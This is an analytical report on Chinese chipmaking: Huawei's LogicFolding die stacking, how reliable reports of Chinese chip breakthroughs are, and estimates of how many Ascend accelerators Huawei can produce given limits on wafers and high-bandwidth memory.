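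In *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, Bùi describes an upper die for computing and a lower die for cache (fast memory inside the processor), input-output circuits and clock generators. Most of the main core's calculating circuits are in the upper die, and its two nearest levels of cache are in the lower die, directly under the circuits that load and store data. The graphics processor, the NPU and the modem are split in a similar way.

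The teardown confirms that Huawei can sell a chip made of two finely bonded dies, with its main blocks spanning both. The die size also supports Huawei's figure of over 50 million bonds, because pads 1.5 micrometres apart would give 444,000 per square millimetre, or 54 million across the whole die. He Tingbo says only 10 to 15% of the bonds carry signals.

There is less evidence that Huawei has folded logic onto logic. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, asks how much logic Huawei has stacked, given that the lower die is mostly cache and input-output. Huawei may have split some critical chains of gates between the dies, and He Tingbo calls this first version "deliberately conservative". But the photographs mostly show memory beneath logic, which is easier to achieve than dividing the logic itself. They also can't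 confirm the figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, because it comes from a formula.

Moving the cache is still useful. A processor constantly reads its nearest cache, so a shorter route saves time and energy, and the move leaves more room for computing on the upper die. Huawei reports that folding raised the speed of its on-chip memory by over 40%.

### Heat, yield and design tools

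Stacking puts two layers that produce heat in the same area, and heat from one layer has to escape through the other. He Tingbo says that the new chip uses less power for the same work, and that designers can spread out its hottest parts so they don't overlap. Filling the lower die with cache also helps, because cache usually runs cooler than circuits that do calculations.

Her own results only partly support this reply. The signal processor's area shrank more than its power use, so it produces 24% more heat per square millimetre. At full speed, the main core, the graphics processor and the NPU also have higher power densities than their predecessors. A phone can tolerate this because it seldom runs at full speed for long. Huawei says the signal processor's power density is already lower than in the old flat design in test chips of the next generation, which have pads 1 micrometre apart.

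He Tingbo's first paper reports a yield of about 100% "with smart redundancy", meaning spare connections that take over from faulty ones. This is plausible for the connections. Geekerwan counted around 80,000 vertical wires that carry power and signals through the lower die. Huawei reports a failure rate below 100 per million and says it can repair 99.9% of failures. At those rates, a chip would start with up to eight faulty wires, but fewer than one chip in a hundred would still have a fault after repair.

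The figure seems to cover only the bonding and its connections, so it leaves out defects in the two dies. One analyst quoted by IT之家 suspects that the overall yield is still low, since Huawei has reserved the chip for its most expensive phones. Transistors on the two wafers can also differ slightly in speed, which makes it harder to synchronize signals across the bond. The vertical wires need clear space around them, which takes up about 8% of the lower die's usable area.

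The design software may take longest to fix. Ordinary tools arrange gates on a plane, but full folding needs software that can place each gate in either layer and check the timing of every path between them. Huawei can't use the leading American tools because it is on a US trade blacklist. It has built preliminary tools, and STEEL Team and colleagues mention a prototype from Peking University. He Tingbo expects most of the work on folding the main processor core to take another three to five years.

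### Others stacked chips first

TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* dismisses LogicFolding as a new name for advanced packaging, and says ideas for stacking logic have existed for five decades without catching on, partly because of cost. AMD already bonds extra cache to its processors and stacks the computing dies of its MI350X accelerator on top of dies for cache and input-output. Intel has sold processors with stacked dies since 2020. According to a report posted in Nenni's *The Truth Behind Huawei's 1.4nm LogicFolding Claim*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the method a breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC, which has worked on such techniques for nearly a decade.

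The critics are right that the basic idea is old, but Huawei bonds the layers more finely and divides each block more closely between them. AMD's stacked cache adds to the large cache that several cores share, while Huawei has moved even the small caches inside each core, which constantly exchange data with the core and so need far more connections. *Stack up your chips* (Sinha, Xu and colleagues at Arm, 2020) warns that the gains from stacking vary with the application, the technology and the design. Whether Huawei's approach is worth the cost also depends on what else a company can buy. For a company with access to EUV, a newer node is often the simpler way to improve a chip.

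A deal with Qualcomm, the American maker of phone chips, suggests that Huawei's version has some value to other companies. On 5 October 2026, Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Licenses Patents on Huawei’s LogicFolding Chip Tech* reported that the two companies' cross-licence included patents on the technique. Qualcomm will also buy some of Huawei's US patents on computing, AI and networking, if regulators approve (Yicai Global's *Huawei, Qualcomm Ink Multi-Year Patent Deal Covering 5G, AI*, 2026).

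The deal doesn't prove that LogicFolding is cheap or has a good yield. Companies sign broad cross-licences partly to avoid lawsuits, and a licence doesn't commit Qualcomm to using the method. If Qualcomm did use LogicFolding, the company could fold circuits made on TSMC's newer nodes, and Huawei would lose some of its gains.

### Ascend accelerators will have to wait

Huawei does not yet use LogicFolding in its Ascend accelerators. He Tingbo's roadmap schedules it for the Ascend 990, around 2030. Until then, the Ascend line will rely on more conventional packaging, including placing dies side by side and stacking them with coarser connections.

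The case for stacking is in some ways stronger for accelerators than for phones. An accelerator's computing power grows with its area, but its links to memory and other chips run through its edges. Doubling each side quadruples the computing power but only doubles the room for links. If the memory sits on top of the processor, its connections can cover the whole surface and grow as fast as the computing power. He Tingbo says moving data accounts for over 80% of the energy used in a large AI cluster, so shorter distances could save a lot of electricity.

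But accelerators are much larger than phone chips and run close to full load for long periods, which worsens both yield and heat problems. At the defect rate assumed earlier, only 30% of 600-square-millimetre dies would be free of defects, and only 9% of bonded pairs. Real yields would be better, because manufacturers can sell an accelerator with a few faulty cores switched off. But each stacked accelerator would still need two large dies instead of one, so Huawei could make more accelerators this way only if SMIC supplied it with more wafers.

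## How far can reports of Chinese chip breakthroughs be trusted?

Anyone who buys a phone with a Kirin 9050 Pro can cut the chip open and measure it. Peking University's matrix solver and Fudan's memory cells aren't for sale, so readers depend on what the developers publish and how journalists report it. The experiments are mostly sound, but the largest speed-ups come from projections or unfair comparisons. But in ordinary chip manufacturing, outsiders have doubted or missed real progress, including SMIC's 7 nm process and a secret prototype of an EUV machine.

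### How "could" became "is"

Peking University's 1,000-fold claim lost some of its conditions as it spread, starting in the paper's own abstract. In their benchmarking section, Zuo and colleagues write that analogue computing could "in the best case" deliver "up to three orders of magnitude" more throughput. That case assumes much larger arrays than they had built, and the comparison is with one core of an Nvidia H100. The abstract says the method "could offer a 1,000 times higher throughput" than "state-of-the-art digital processors", without mentioning a best case or a single core, and the paper's conclusions don't mention speed.

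The *South China Morning Post* article that Peking University reposted restored one condition, that the device could be 1,000 times as fast "with future improvements". But the article compares the device with the whole H100. It also reports the team's statement that the device had "already surpassed" top GPUs on medium-sized matrix equations. In the paper, the solver overtakes the GPU cores in a projection for arrays 32 wide.

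The headline of Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* again drops the condition and states that the chip "is 1,000 times faster than high-end Nvidia GPUs". The subheading is more careful ("may be capable"), but the article presents the future improvements as already made. It says the team got a device that "trounced" the GPUs "by making adjustments".

Nobody had to invent anything for this to happen, because successive retellings repeated the number but left out its conditions. Readers can often find the missing conditions by searching the paper's benchmarking section, rather than its abstract, for words such as "projected", "assumed" and "normalize".

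Researchers also tend to be more careful when they write for specialists. Zhong Sun, who led the Peking University work, co-wrote the part on in-memory computing in the 2026 review by Ulmann and colleagues. That part describes practical deployment as still "challenging" because of problems such as drift and wear.

### From a simulation to a working fleet

A claim about a device is easier to judge once the reader knows which stage of development the device has reached. The stages below are a rough guide, and some projects skip one or go through two at once.

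| Stage | What exists | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A calculation of how a device should behave | Whether anyone can build it |
| Single device | One working cell or component | Whether thousands would behave alike |
| Array | Many cells working together, often with laboratory equipment around them | The cost of control circuits and converters |
| Complete chip | A prototype with its main circuits in place | Whether a factory can repeat it |
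| Tape-out | A finished design at the factory; in Chinese reports, often the first samples too | Yield, price and reliability |
| Volume production | Chips that customers can buy | How many the factory can make, and at what cost |
| Working fleet | Thousands of chips doing useful work together | How well the fleet holds up over years of use |

Devices can lose much of their advantage when they are scaled up from a single cell to a complete chip. Fudan's complete chip writes far more slowly than the group's fastest single cell, though the chip uses a different kind of cell.

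News reports often group together chips at different stages of development. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents a series of advances as signs of one broad movement. The memory maker CXMT had announced mass production of a new generation of DRAM, and the GPU company MetaX said its C600 had been in mass production since May. But the list also includes MetaX's C700, which was still being designed, and a Huawei accelerator due in early 2027. The article does quote an economist, Liu Gang, who says that China still lags in advanced manufacturing and that a new architecture isn't enough if factories can't keep up.

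### What to ask about a speed-up

Readers also need to know which task the device performed, at what precision, and which chip it was compared with. They need to know whether the developers measured the result or projected it, whether the figure includes the converters and memory that the device would need in use, and who checked it. The table covers these points for the main Chinese devices.

| Claim | Task and precision | Compared with | Basis | What the figure leaves out | Stage |
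|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking University matrix solver: 1,000 times as fast | Matrix equations, 24-bit | One core of an H100 | Projected from 4 × 4 circuits | Writing the matrix into the cells | Array |
| Anatrix AX100: 20 to 207 times the throughput | 128 × 128 matrices, precision unpublished | Existing digital chips | Company evaluation | Array size and the time to write a matrix | Tape-out, with samples |
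| Fudan PoX: 400-picosecond write | Writing one bit | SRAM from around 1999 | Measured | Selecting, erasing and checking cells | Single device |
| Fudan Guiyi: one electron per bit | Storing one bit | DRAM, with about 200,000 electrons | Measured for 5,000 seconds | Energy for charging the wires | Single device |
| ACCEL: 3,000 times as fast | Sorting photographs into three classes, 82% correct | A100 handling one image at a time | Measured | The GPU's speed on large batches | Complete chip, with separate optics |
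| LightGen: over 100 times as fast | Generating and editing images | A100 | Measured | Newer GPUs | Complete chip |
| Brain-modelling chip: 50 to 478 times as fast | Mapping the brain's surface, error tolerance of one in ten million | A100 | Measured and simulated | Newer GPUs | Complete chip |
| Optical links: over 100 times as fast | Removing noise from small images | Unnamed GPU, at under 0.1% of its peak | Measured | The same chips joined by copper | Laboratory system of five chips |
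| Huawei LogicFolding: 55% denser | Transistors per unit of footprint | Huawei's previous chip | Calculated from cell dimensions | The second layer of silicon | Volume production |

None of these results involves training a large language model. Every figure in the table comes from the people who built the device. Journal referees examine a paper's reasoning, but they seldom repeat its hardware tests. The Kirin 9050 Pro is the only one of these devices that outsiders have taken apart, and they couldn't confirm the density figure from their photographs.

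The Peking University paper's projections include the time and energy used by the converters, so on this point the paper is better than the headlines about it suggest. Analogue chips can look far more efficient when their developers count only the array.

Comparing a new device with an old chip also makes the device look better. Three rows of the table use Nvidia's A100, which is six years old, as the comparison. Nvidia's Rubin has about 13 times the A100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, so a 100-fold lead over an A100 would shrink to about eightfold over a Rubin running at the same fraction of its peak speed.

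A report can be accurate and still mislead through its choice of measurement. STEEL Team and colleagues found that the tightest wires on SMIC's N+3 process are 32.5 nm apart, about 10% closer than the 36 nm on Intel's newest process, 18A. They call this comparison true but "cherry picked". Density also depends on other dimensions, and *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's process is 38% behind Intel's in density.

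A product launch doesn't necessarily add new evidence either. In July 2026, Deng reported Huawei's figures for LogicFolding from a company paper. Two months later, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) described the finished chip as the first commercial test of the idea, but the article's figures for power savings still came from Huawei. Independent evidence came only when other people photographed the dies.

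### How long new chip technology takes

Chip technologies normally move slowly from the laboratory to the factory in every country. Two of the most important techniques in today's chips each took about two decades, and other promising technologies reached customers but had no lasting success.

| Technology | Starting point | First products | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinFET transistors | Hitachi device, Japan, 1989 | Intel, United States, 2012 | Standard in advanced processors |
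| EUV lithography | ASML prototype, Netherlands, 2001 | Commercial chips, 2019 | Standard at the leading edge |
| Optane memory | Announced by Intel and Micron, United States, 2015 | 2017 | Intel began closing the business in 2022 |
| Mythic's analogue AI chips | Company founded in the United States, 2012 | About 2021 | Ran out of money in 2022; new investors revived it in 2023 |

In a FinFET, the channel stands up from the silicon like a fin and the gate wraps around three sides of it, so the gate can shut off the current more completely. The wait was about 13 years if counted from the version that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built in the late 1990s. The EUV dates come from Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which adds that ASML spent billions of euros over that period.

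Optane is a useful warning because Intel and Micron also announced that its memory would be up to 1,000 times faster than the NAND flash in storage drives. The first data-centre drive responded in roughly 10 microseconds, about ten times as fast as a good flash drive. Faster memory cells couldn't remove the delays in the drive's controller, the software and the connection to the processor. Optane also cost more than flash and was slower than DRAM, which left it a narrow market between the two.

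Mythic stored a neural network's weights in flash cells and multiplied with them directly, much as the Peking University group's multiplication arrays do. It had working chips and well over $100 million from investors, but it ran out of money before it had enough sales.

Four examples are too few to give a reliable average. FinFETs and EUV are also famous because they succeeded, and most laboratory devices never reach a factory. On that record, a new kind of memory or processor now at the single-device or array stage would be unlikely to matter commercially before the mid-2030s, if it ever does.

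Copying a proven technology is faster than inventing one. SMIC began making FinFET chips in 2019, seven years after Intel and thirty years after Hitachi's device. If China's EUV project took as long as ASML's, the prototype it finished in 2025 would lead to commercial chips in 2043. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was realistic for working chips, an earlier milestone than commercial production. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, points out that China isn't "starting from zero" because commercial EUV already exists. The project also has former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. The long histories of FinFETs and EUV are therefore a better guide to how long Fudan's memory will take to reach the market than to how long China's lithography will take.

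### The phone chip that surprised Washington

In late August 2023, Huawei quietly put the Mate 60 Pro on sale while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. The Canadian research firm TechInsights took one apart and published its first findings about a day later. The processor, the Kirin 9000s, measured 107 square millimetres and had features that identified SMIC as the manufacturer. Its gates, fins and wires were closer together than in SMIC's 14 nm process but farther apart than in a 5 nm process, so TechInsights concluded that it was a 7 nm chip.

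Many national security experts had thought that China lacked the tools to make such a chip, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Upset’ Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips ‘at scale’*. Raimondo told Congress that she was upset but that there was "no evidence" of production at scale. Rubio (2023), then a senator, wrote to her department that the chip might be a real breakthrough, or might have been made with uneconomical older processes or from stockpiled parts. The teardown was strong evidence that the chip wasn't a stockpiled foreign processor, but it couldn't show whether SMIC was making the chips economically.

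Washington had a warning in 2022, when TechInsights examined a chip for mining Bitcoin and reported in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that SMIC appeared to have used 7 nm technology. Engineers argued about whether to call it 7 nm. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, noted that SMIC's fins were further apart than those of TSMC's 10 nm process, and that its gates and wires had the same spacing as TSMC's.

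The sceptics had reasonable grounds, because a mining chip repeats one simple calculation and needs little memory, which makes it much easier to make than a phone processor. But they were wrong to treat the lack of EUV as proof that China couldn't make a 7 nm chip. TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 with DUV, a more expensive method.

Doubts about whether China can make advanced chips in quantity now apply more to AI accelerators than to phone chips. *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, acknowledged weaknesses in the export controls but judged that they were still limiting China's output of the most advanced chips. SMIC has since used improved versions of the process to make chips for several generations of Huawei phones, so it can make phone chips in quantity. Making large AI accelerators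 in quantity is harder, and phone sales don't show that SMIC can do it.

### The secret EUV machine

Outsiders also missed the EUV prototype. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team in Shenzhen completed it in early 2025. That April, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. The public learned of the machine in December.

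Fouquet may still be right. The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip, and its builders had struggled to obtain optics as good as those Germany's Zeiss makes for ASML. Koch's test of meaningful progress is whether the light source is powerful, reliable and clean enough. Reuters later reported, in 2026, that the machine was still years from production.

The evidence is also much weaker than for the phone chip. It comes mainly from anonymous sources, and no outside engineer has published an inspection of the machine. Still, the report is a good reason to shorten analysts' forecasts that China would need about a decade to match the West.

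### Who gains from a good or bad story?

Universities gain attention, funding and students from a striking result, and a company such as Anatrix may be trying to sell the technology. American and European universities have much the same incentives. Chinese state media also have a motive to present sanctions as a failure and self-reliance as a success.

Listed companies gain when their share prices rise, as Lightelligence's did sharply on its first day of trading. Huawei also sells phones, and according to Global Voices (2023) it flooded social media with advertisements for the Mate 60 under a slogan that means "leading by a long shot". Chinese users joked that US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was the phone's spokesperson, because American pressure had supposedly helped China develop its chip.

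Companies under sanctions may prefer to keep quiet about their manufacturing. After the Mate 60 came out, a senior US official said SMIC had "potentially" broken American law, and the Biden administration considered blacklisting companies it suspected might make chips for Huawei (Fortune, 2024). A published list of suppliers and processes would help investigators decide whom to target. At the EUV laboratory, recruits worked under false names and carried false identity cards.

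A university usually publicises a new device as early as it can, while a sanctioned manufacturer has reasons to hide a process until the product is in shops. This helps explain why news coverage overstates some advances and misses others, so the number of breakthroughs reported is a poor measure of China's progress.

American interests are just as mixed. Nvidia loses sales to export controls, so it benefits if Washington believes that Huawei will fill the gap. It also has to persuade investors that Huawei isn't about to overtake it. Jensen Huang's verdict that LogicFolding is a breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC suits both purposes. American AI laboratories can cite Chinese progress when they want lighter regulation or more public support, and those that favour strict controls can cite China's shortage of chips as proof that the controls work.

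Advocates of stricter controls can use either story too, citing a Chinese success as evidence that the rules have holes or a Chinese failure as evidence that they are worth keeping. Raimondo used both. In October 2023, she told senators that reports of the Huawei chip were "incredibly disturbing" and asked for "different tools" to enforce the rules, according to Fortune (2023). In April 2024, she stressed that the chip was "years behind" American ones. Both statements can be true, since a chip may be years behind the leaders and still be far better than the controls were meant to allow. Having an incentive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to look for better evidence.

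### Evidence that is hard to fake

Teardowns are probably the best evidence about a process, because a company can't easily sell thousands of phones with a fake chip inside. They also correct both overestimates and underestimates. Observers speculated for months that Huawei's Kirin 9030 might be a 5 nm chip, until TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* established that its process was denser than SMIC's earlier ones but much less dense than commercial 5 nm processes. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* points out that SMIC had published no roadmap that would have answered the question.

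A teardown can't reveal how many chips the factory threw away, so analysts have to estimate the yield. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3 won't be a viable process for data-centre accelerators, because DUV's limits and the newness of the process would lead to low yields on such large chips. This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the firm's finding that the phone chip exists, and outsiders have underestimated SMIC before.

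Customer benchmarks can test software, reliability and speed on real work, which a teardown can't. If a customer ran the same model on Chinese and American accelerators and published the cost per token, that would be better evidence than any peak speed figure. Shared tests such as MLPerf, in which companies run the same tasks under common rules, also make it harder for a chipmaker to choose a weak rival for comparison. Sales alone are less convincing if customers can't get Nvidia's chips or are under political pressure to buy Chinese ones.

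Trade data is useful for checking claims of breakthroughs because much of it comes from outside the Chinese chip industry. ASML, which has to report accurately to its shareholders, earned about 16% of its net sales in China in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters. Chinese chipmakers were still buying many of its DUV machines, which suggests that Chinese tools couldn't yet replace them.

Broad trade totals are much less informative. Ma cites Chinese customs figures showing that exports of integrated circuits reached $216 billion in the first seven months of 2026, up 99.5% from a year earlier. Readers can't tell from this total how many AI accelerators Chinese factories produced, because it includes every kind of chip, even those that foreign companies make in China, and rises with prices as well as quantities.

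A trained model is the most direct evidence of working AI compute. If a developer releases the model and discloses its size and training data, outsiders can estimate how much computation the training took. But they can't tell from the model which chips were used. The developer might have used Nvidia chips bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad, and might have reduced the compute needed through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. To show that Chinese hardware can train frontier models, a developer would need to name the chips and release records of the training run, including its speed and failures. Ideally, it would also let an outside team repeat part of the run on the same machines.

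## How much AI computing power can China produce?

China's domestically produced AI compute comes from ordinary digital accelerators, most of them Huawei's. None of the country's AI compute comes from analogue, optical or single-electron devices yet. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, with the combined peak speed of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million H100s, about 26 times as much.

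A simple formula gives the most a country can make:

compute per year = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × performance per die

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how much AI computing power China can produce, because an accelerator can't be sold without memory. In 2026, SMIC, the chipmaker that Huawei relies on, could probably produce several times as many Ascend dies as Huawei can find memory for.

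### The Ascend chips

Huawei's main accelerator in 2025 was the 910C, which joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. It was only partly Chinese. A teardown found dies made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

Its successor, the 950, has two smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres and comes in two versions. The 950PR is for "prefill", in which a model reads the user's prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so each fetch from memory serves many calculations and slow memory does little harm. The 950DT is for training and for "decode", in which the model writes its answer one token at a time and rereads its weights for each token. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something like LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones, which saves Huawei's scarce HBM for the 950DT.

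In September 2025, Huawei announced plans for its Ascend 960 and 970 series. A year later, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), it moved the 960DT up three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, and promised a new chip every year until 2029. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) dates the 970 to 2028 and the 980 to 2029. The 990, the first Ascend with LogicFolding, should come around 2030.

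| Chip | Available | Peak 4-bit speed, petaFLOPS | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | None (about 0.8 at 16 bits) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Due early 2027 | About 8, implied by cluster figures | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
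| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 35 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s on Nvidia's current specification; 22 TB/s according to Epoch AI |

The 960DT's memory figures come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Its speed is less certain. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) gives 120 exaFLOPS for a cluster of 15,488 chips, or 7.7 petaFLOPS per chip, presumably with 4-bit numbers. Huawei's 2025 plan for a cluster of that size was 30 exaFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, according to Converge Digest. The change in number format therefore accounts for a factor of two in the apparent fourfold improvement. The other factor of two looks like a real design change, since *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR's 4-bit speed is double what Huawei had led people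 to expect.

Nvidia's Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's 950 at 4-bit precision. It would be about 4.5 times as fast as the 960 at 4 bits, and about nine times as fast at 8 bits if Huawei hasn't changed the 960's planned 8-bit speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is three to four years behind Nvidia, partly because the 950 has half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

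Huawei is closer to Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on computing speed. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the 4-bit speed of Huawei's 950DT but only twice its bandwidth. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the two chips would offer the same bandwidth per dollar. For generating text, bandwidth per dollar is often a more useful comparison than speed per dollar.

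### How many chips come out of a wafer?

About 140 dies of 400 square millimetres fit on a standard 300 mm wafer. How many of them work depends on the density of defects and the size of the die:

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, the share of dies that work. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, which implies 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre. At that density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35% of Huawei's Ascend 950 dies and 18% of its Ascend 910C dies.

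This explains why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller. A wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size. At an 18% yield, 14 of them work, enough for seven accelerators. The same wafer would yield 49 working 950 dies, enough for 24 accelerators. Each 950 is slower than a 910C by Epoch AI's measure, but Huawei would still get about twice as much computing power from the wafer.

SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and better at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It says the Ascend line needs at most 20,000 wafers a month. The table shows what that many would produce in a year if every wafer carried Ascend 950 dies and the memory supply were unlimited.

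| Yield | Good dies | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 million | 1.7 million | 0.8 million |
| 20% | 6.7 million | 3.4 million | 1.7 million |
| 35% | 11.8 million | 5.9 million | 3.0 million |
| 50% | 16.8 million | 8.4 million | 4.2 million |
| 70% | 23.5 million | 11.8 million | 5.9 million |

Each 950 accelerator counts here as about 0.5 H100-equivalents because its peak 8-bit speed is about half the H100's. The table leaves out losses in packaging, where the dies are joined to memory. It also assumes every defect ruins a die, which is too pessimistic.

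Output is proportional to yield, so raising yield from 35% to 70% would increase output as much as adding a second set of factories. But even a 10% yield would produce more accelerators than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million 950-series chips, which would need only about 4,500 wafers a month, or 8% of SMIC's advanced capacity, at a 35% yield and with a fifth of the packages lost.

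The calculation could be an overestimate. TrendForce (2025) reports doubts similar to TechInsights' about the yield of N+3, SMIC's newest process. But yield would have to be extremely low for dies to become scarcer than memory.

Slow production also delays any improvement. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar nodes. At that pace, chips finished in 2026 come from wafers SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026, so a factory line that opened this summer will add almost nothing to this year's total.

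### Memory is the bottleneck

Before American controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of it. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, production of the 910C and its predecessor had used about 7.6 million, including those lost in faulty packages. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, since each needs eight stacks and a fifth of the packages fail. Memory smuggled in 2025 freed up enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

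The stockpile should run out in 2026, so much of this year's output can't be repeated. The last column below breaks down Epoch AI's total by chip.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR-type memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
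| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Foreign memory accounts for about 43% of the computing power and Chinese HBM for 14%. If Chinese HBM were the only memory available, Huawei would be about 200 times behind Nvidia. The smuggling figures are speculative. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's memory, and says readers should treat them as a scenario.

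HBM is hard to make because a factory has to stack thin memory dies, connect them with thousands of vertical wires and throw away the whole stack if too many connections fail. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, has only recently started making it. Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis' estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and will devote 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A smaller company, XMC, adds about a tenth as much. Chinese HBM is around two generations behind the best, and CXMT is probably making stacks of eight dies while its foreign rivals make taller ones.

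Although capacity rises sixfold within the year, from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers, most of the extra wafers start too late to become finished accelerators before January. Epoch AI assumes that turning a wafer into a chip takes five months and that the capacity figures are year-end rates. Together, these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

By 2028, Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support about a million H100-equivalents a year, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The reason for the gap will have changed:

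2026: 73 times the usable HBM × 2.7 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 200

2028: 11 times the usable HBM × 9 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 100

China would catch up quickly in memory, while Nvidia added more computing power per gigabyte. Huawei could do that too, and the revised 960 seems to be a step in that direction. If Huawei doubled its 8-bit speed per gigabyte, its share in 2028 would rise from 1% to about 2%, provided SMIC could supply the extra silicon.

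The range of possible outcomes is much wider by 2030. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes China will make 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, up to twenty times its present output but no more than 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Smuggling in ten times Huawei's domestic supply in 2028 would have a similar effect, bringing its output to about 11% of Nvidia's at a cost of over $40 billion.

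Huawei can also avoid HBM, as it did with the 950PR, but this makes decoding slower. Software can also reduce the need for HBM. The Chinese developer MiniMax moves part of its M4 model's key-value cache, the stored results for earlier tokens, onto solid-state drives. Chinese companies therefore have ways around the shortage that aren't reflected in a count of HBM stacks, but Nvidia has such options too.

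### Making more wafers without EUV

Memory won't always be the limit. If CXMT meets its targets, Huawei will want many more wafers from SMIC, and so will its competitors.

SMIC's total capacity is a poor guide to how much advanced-chip capacity it could have. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports a total of about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September, counted in units of older, eight-inch wafers. That is equivalent to roughly 500,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips. SemiAnalysis' figure of 60,000 would be 12% of that, and the rest makes simpler chips for uses such as cars and power supplies. Huawei is also building its own factories, which add to the uncertainty because outsiders know little about them.

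All the advanced lines depend on DUV machines, nearly all made by ASML. Chinese chipmakers stocked up while they could, and in 2024 they accounted for over a third of ASML's machine sales. An installed machine can work for many years if engineers can service it and replace its parts. These machines therefore help China maintain current production more than expand it, especially since each extra pass of multiple patterning adds machine time per wafer.

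Chinese DUV scanners would remove China's dependence on ASML. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. A scanner needs to align each pass with the previous one to within a few nanometres, thousands of times a day, so even if the test succeeds, replacing ASML's machines would still be a long way off.

More DUV machines would increase the number of wafers but do little to improve each die's performance. SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to increase density by only 20%, while TSMC's process also improves. It forecasts that Nvidia will keep a roughly twofold density advantage through 2030.

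EUV could change this, but probably not in this decade. People close to the Shenzhen prototype think 2030 is a realistic date for its first working chips, and Epoch AI expects China's own machines to arrive after 2030. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert, told Ma in September that China's momentum was "unstoppable", but two months later he told Tao that the most advanced lithography machines were still a bottleneck. Even if the first chips come in 2030, SMIC would still need to build several machines, develop a process around them and raise its yield before EUV increased the supply of accelerators.

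### Cambricon, Alibaba and the others

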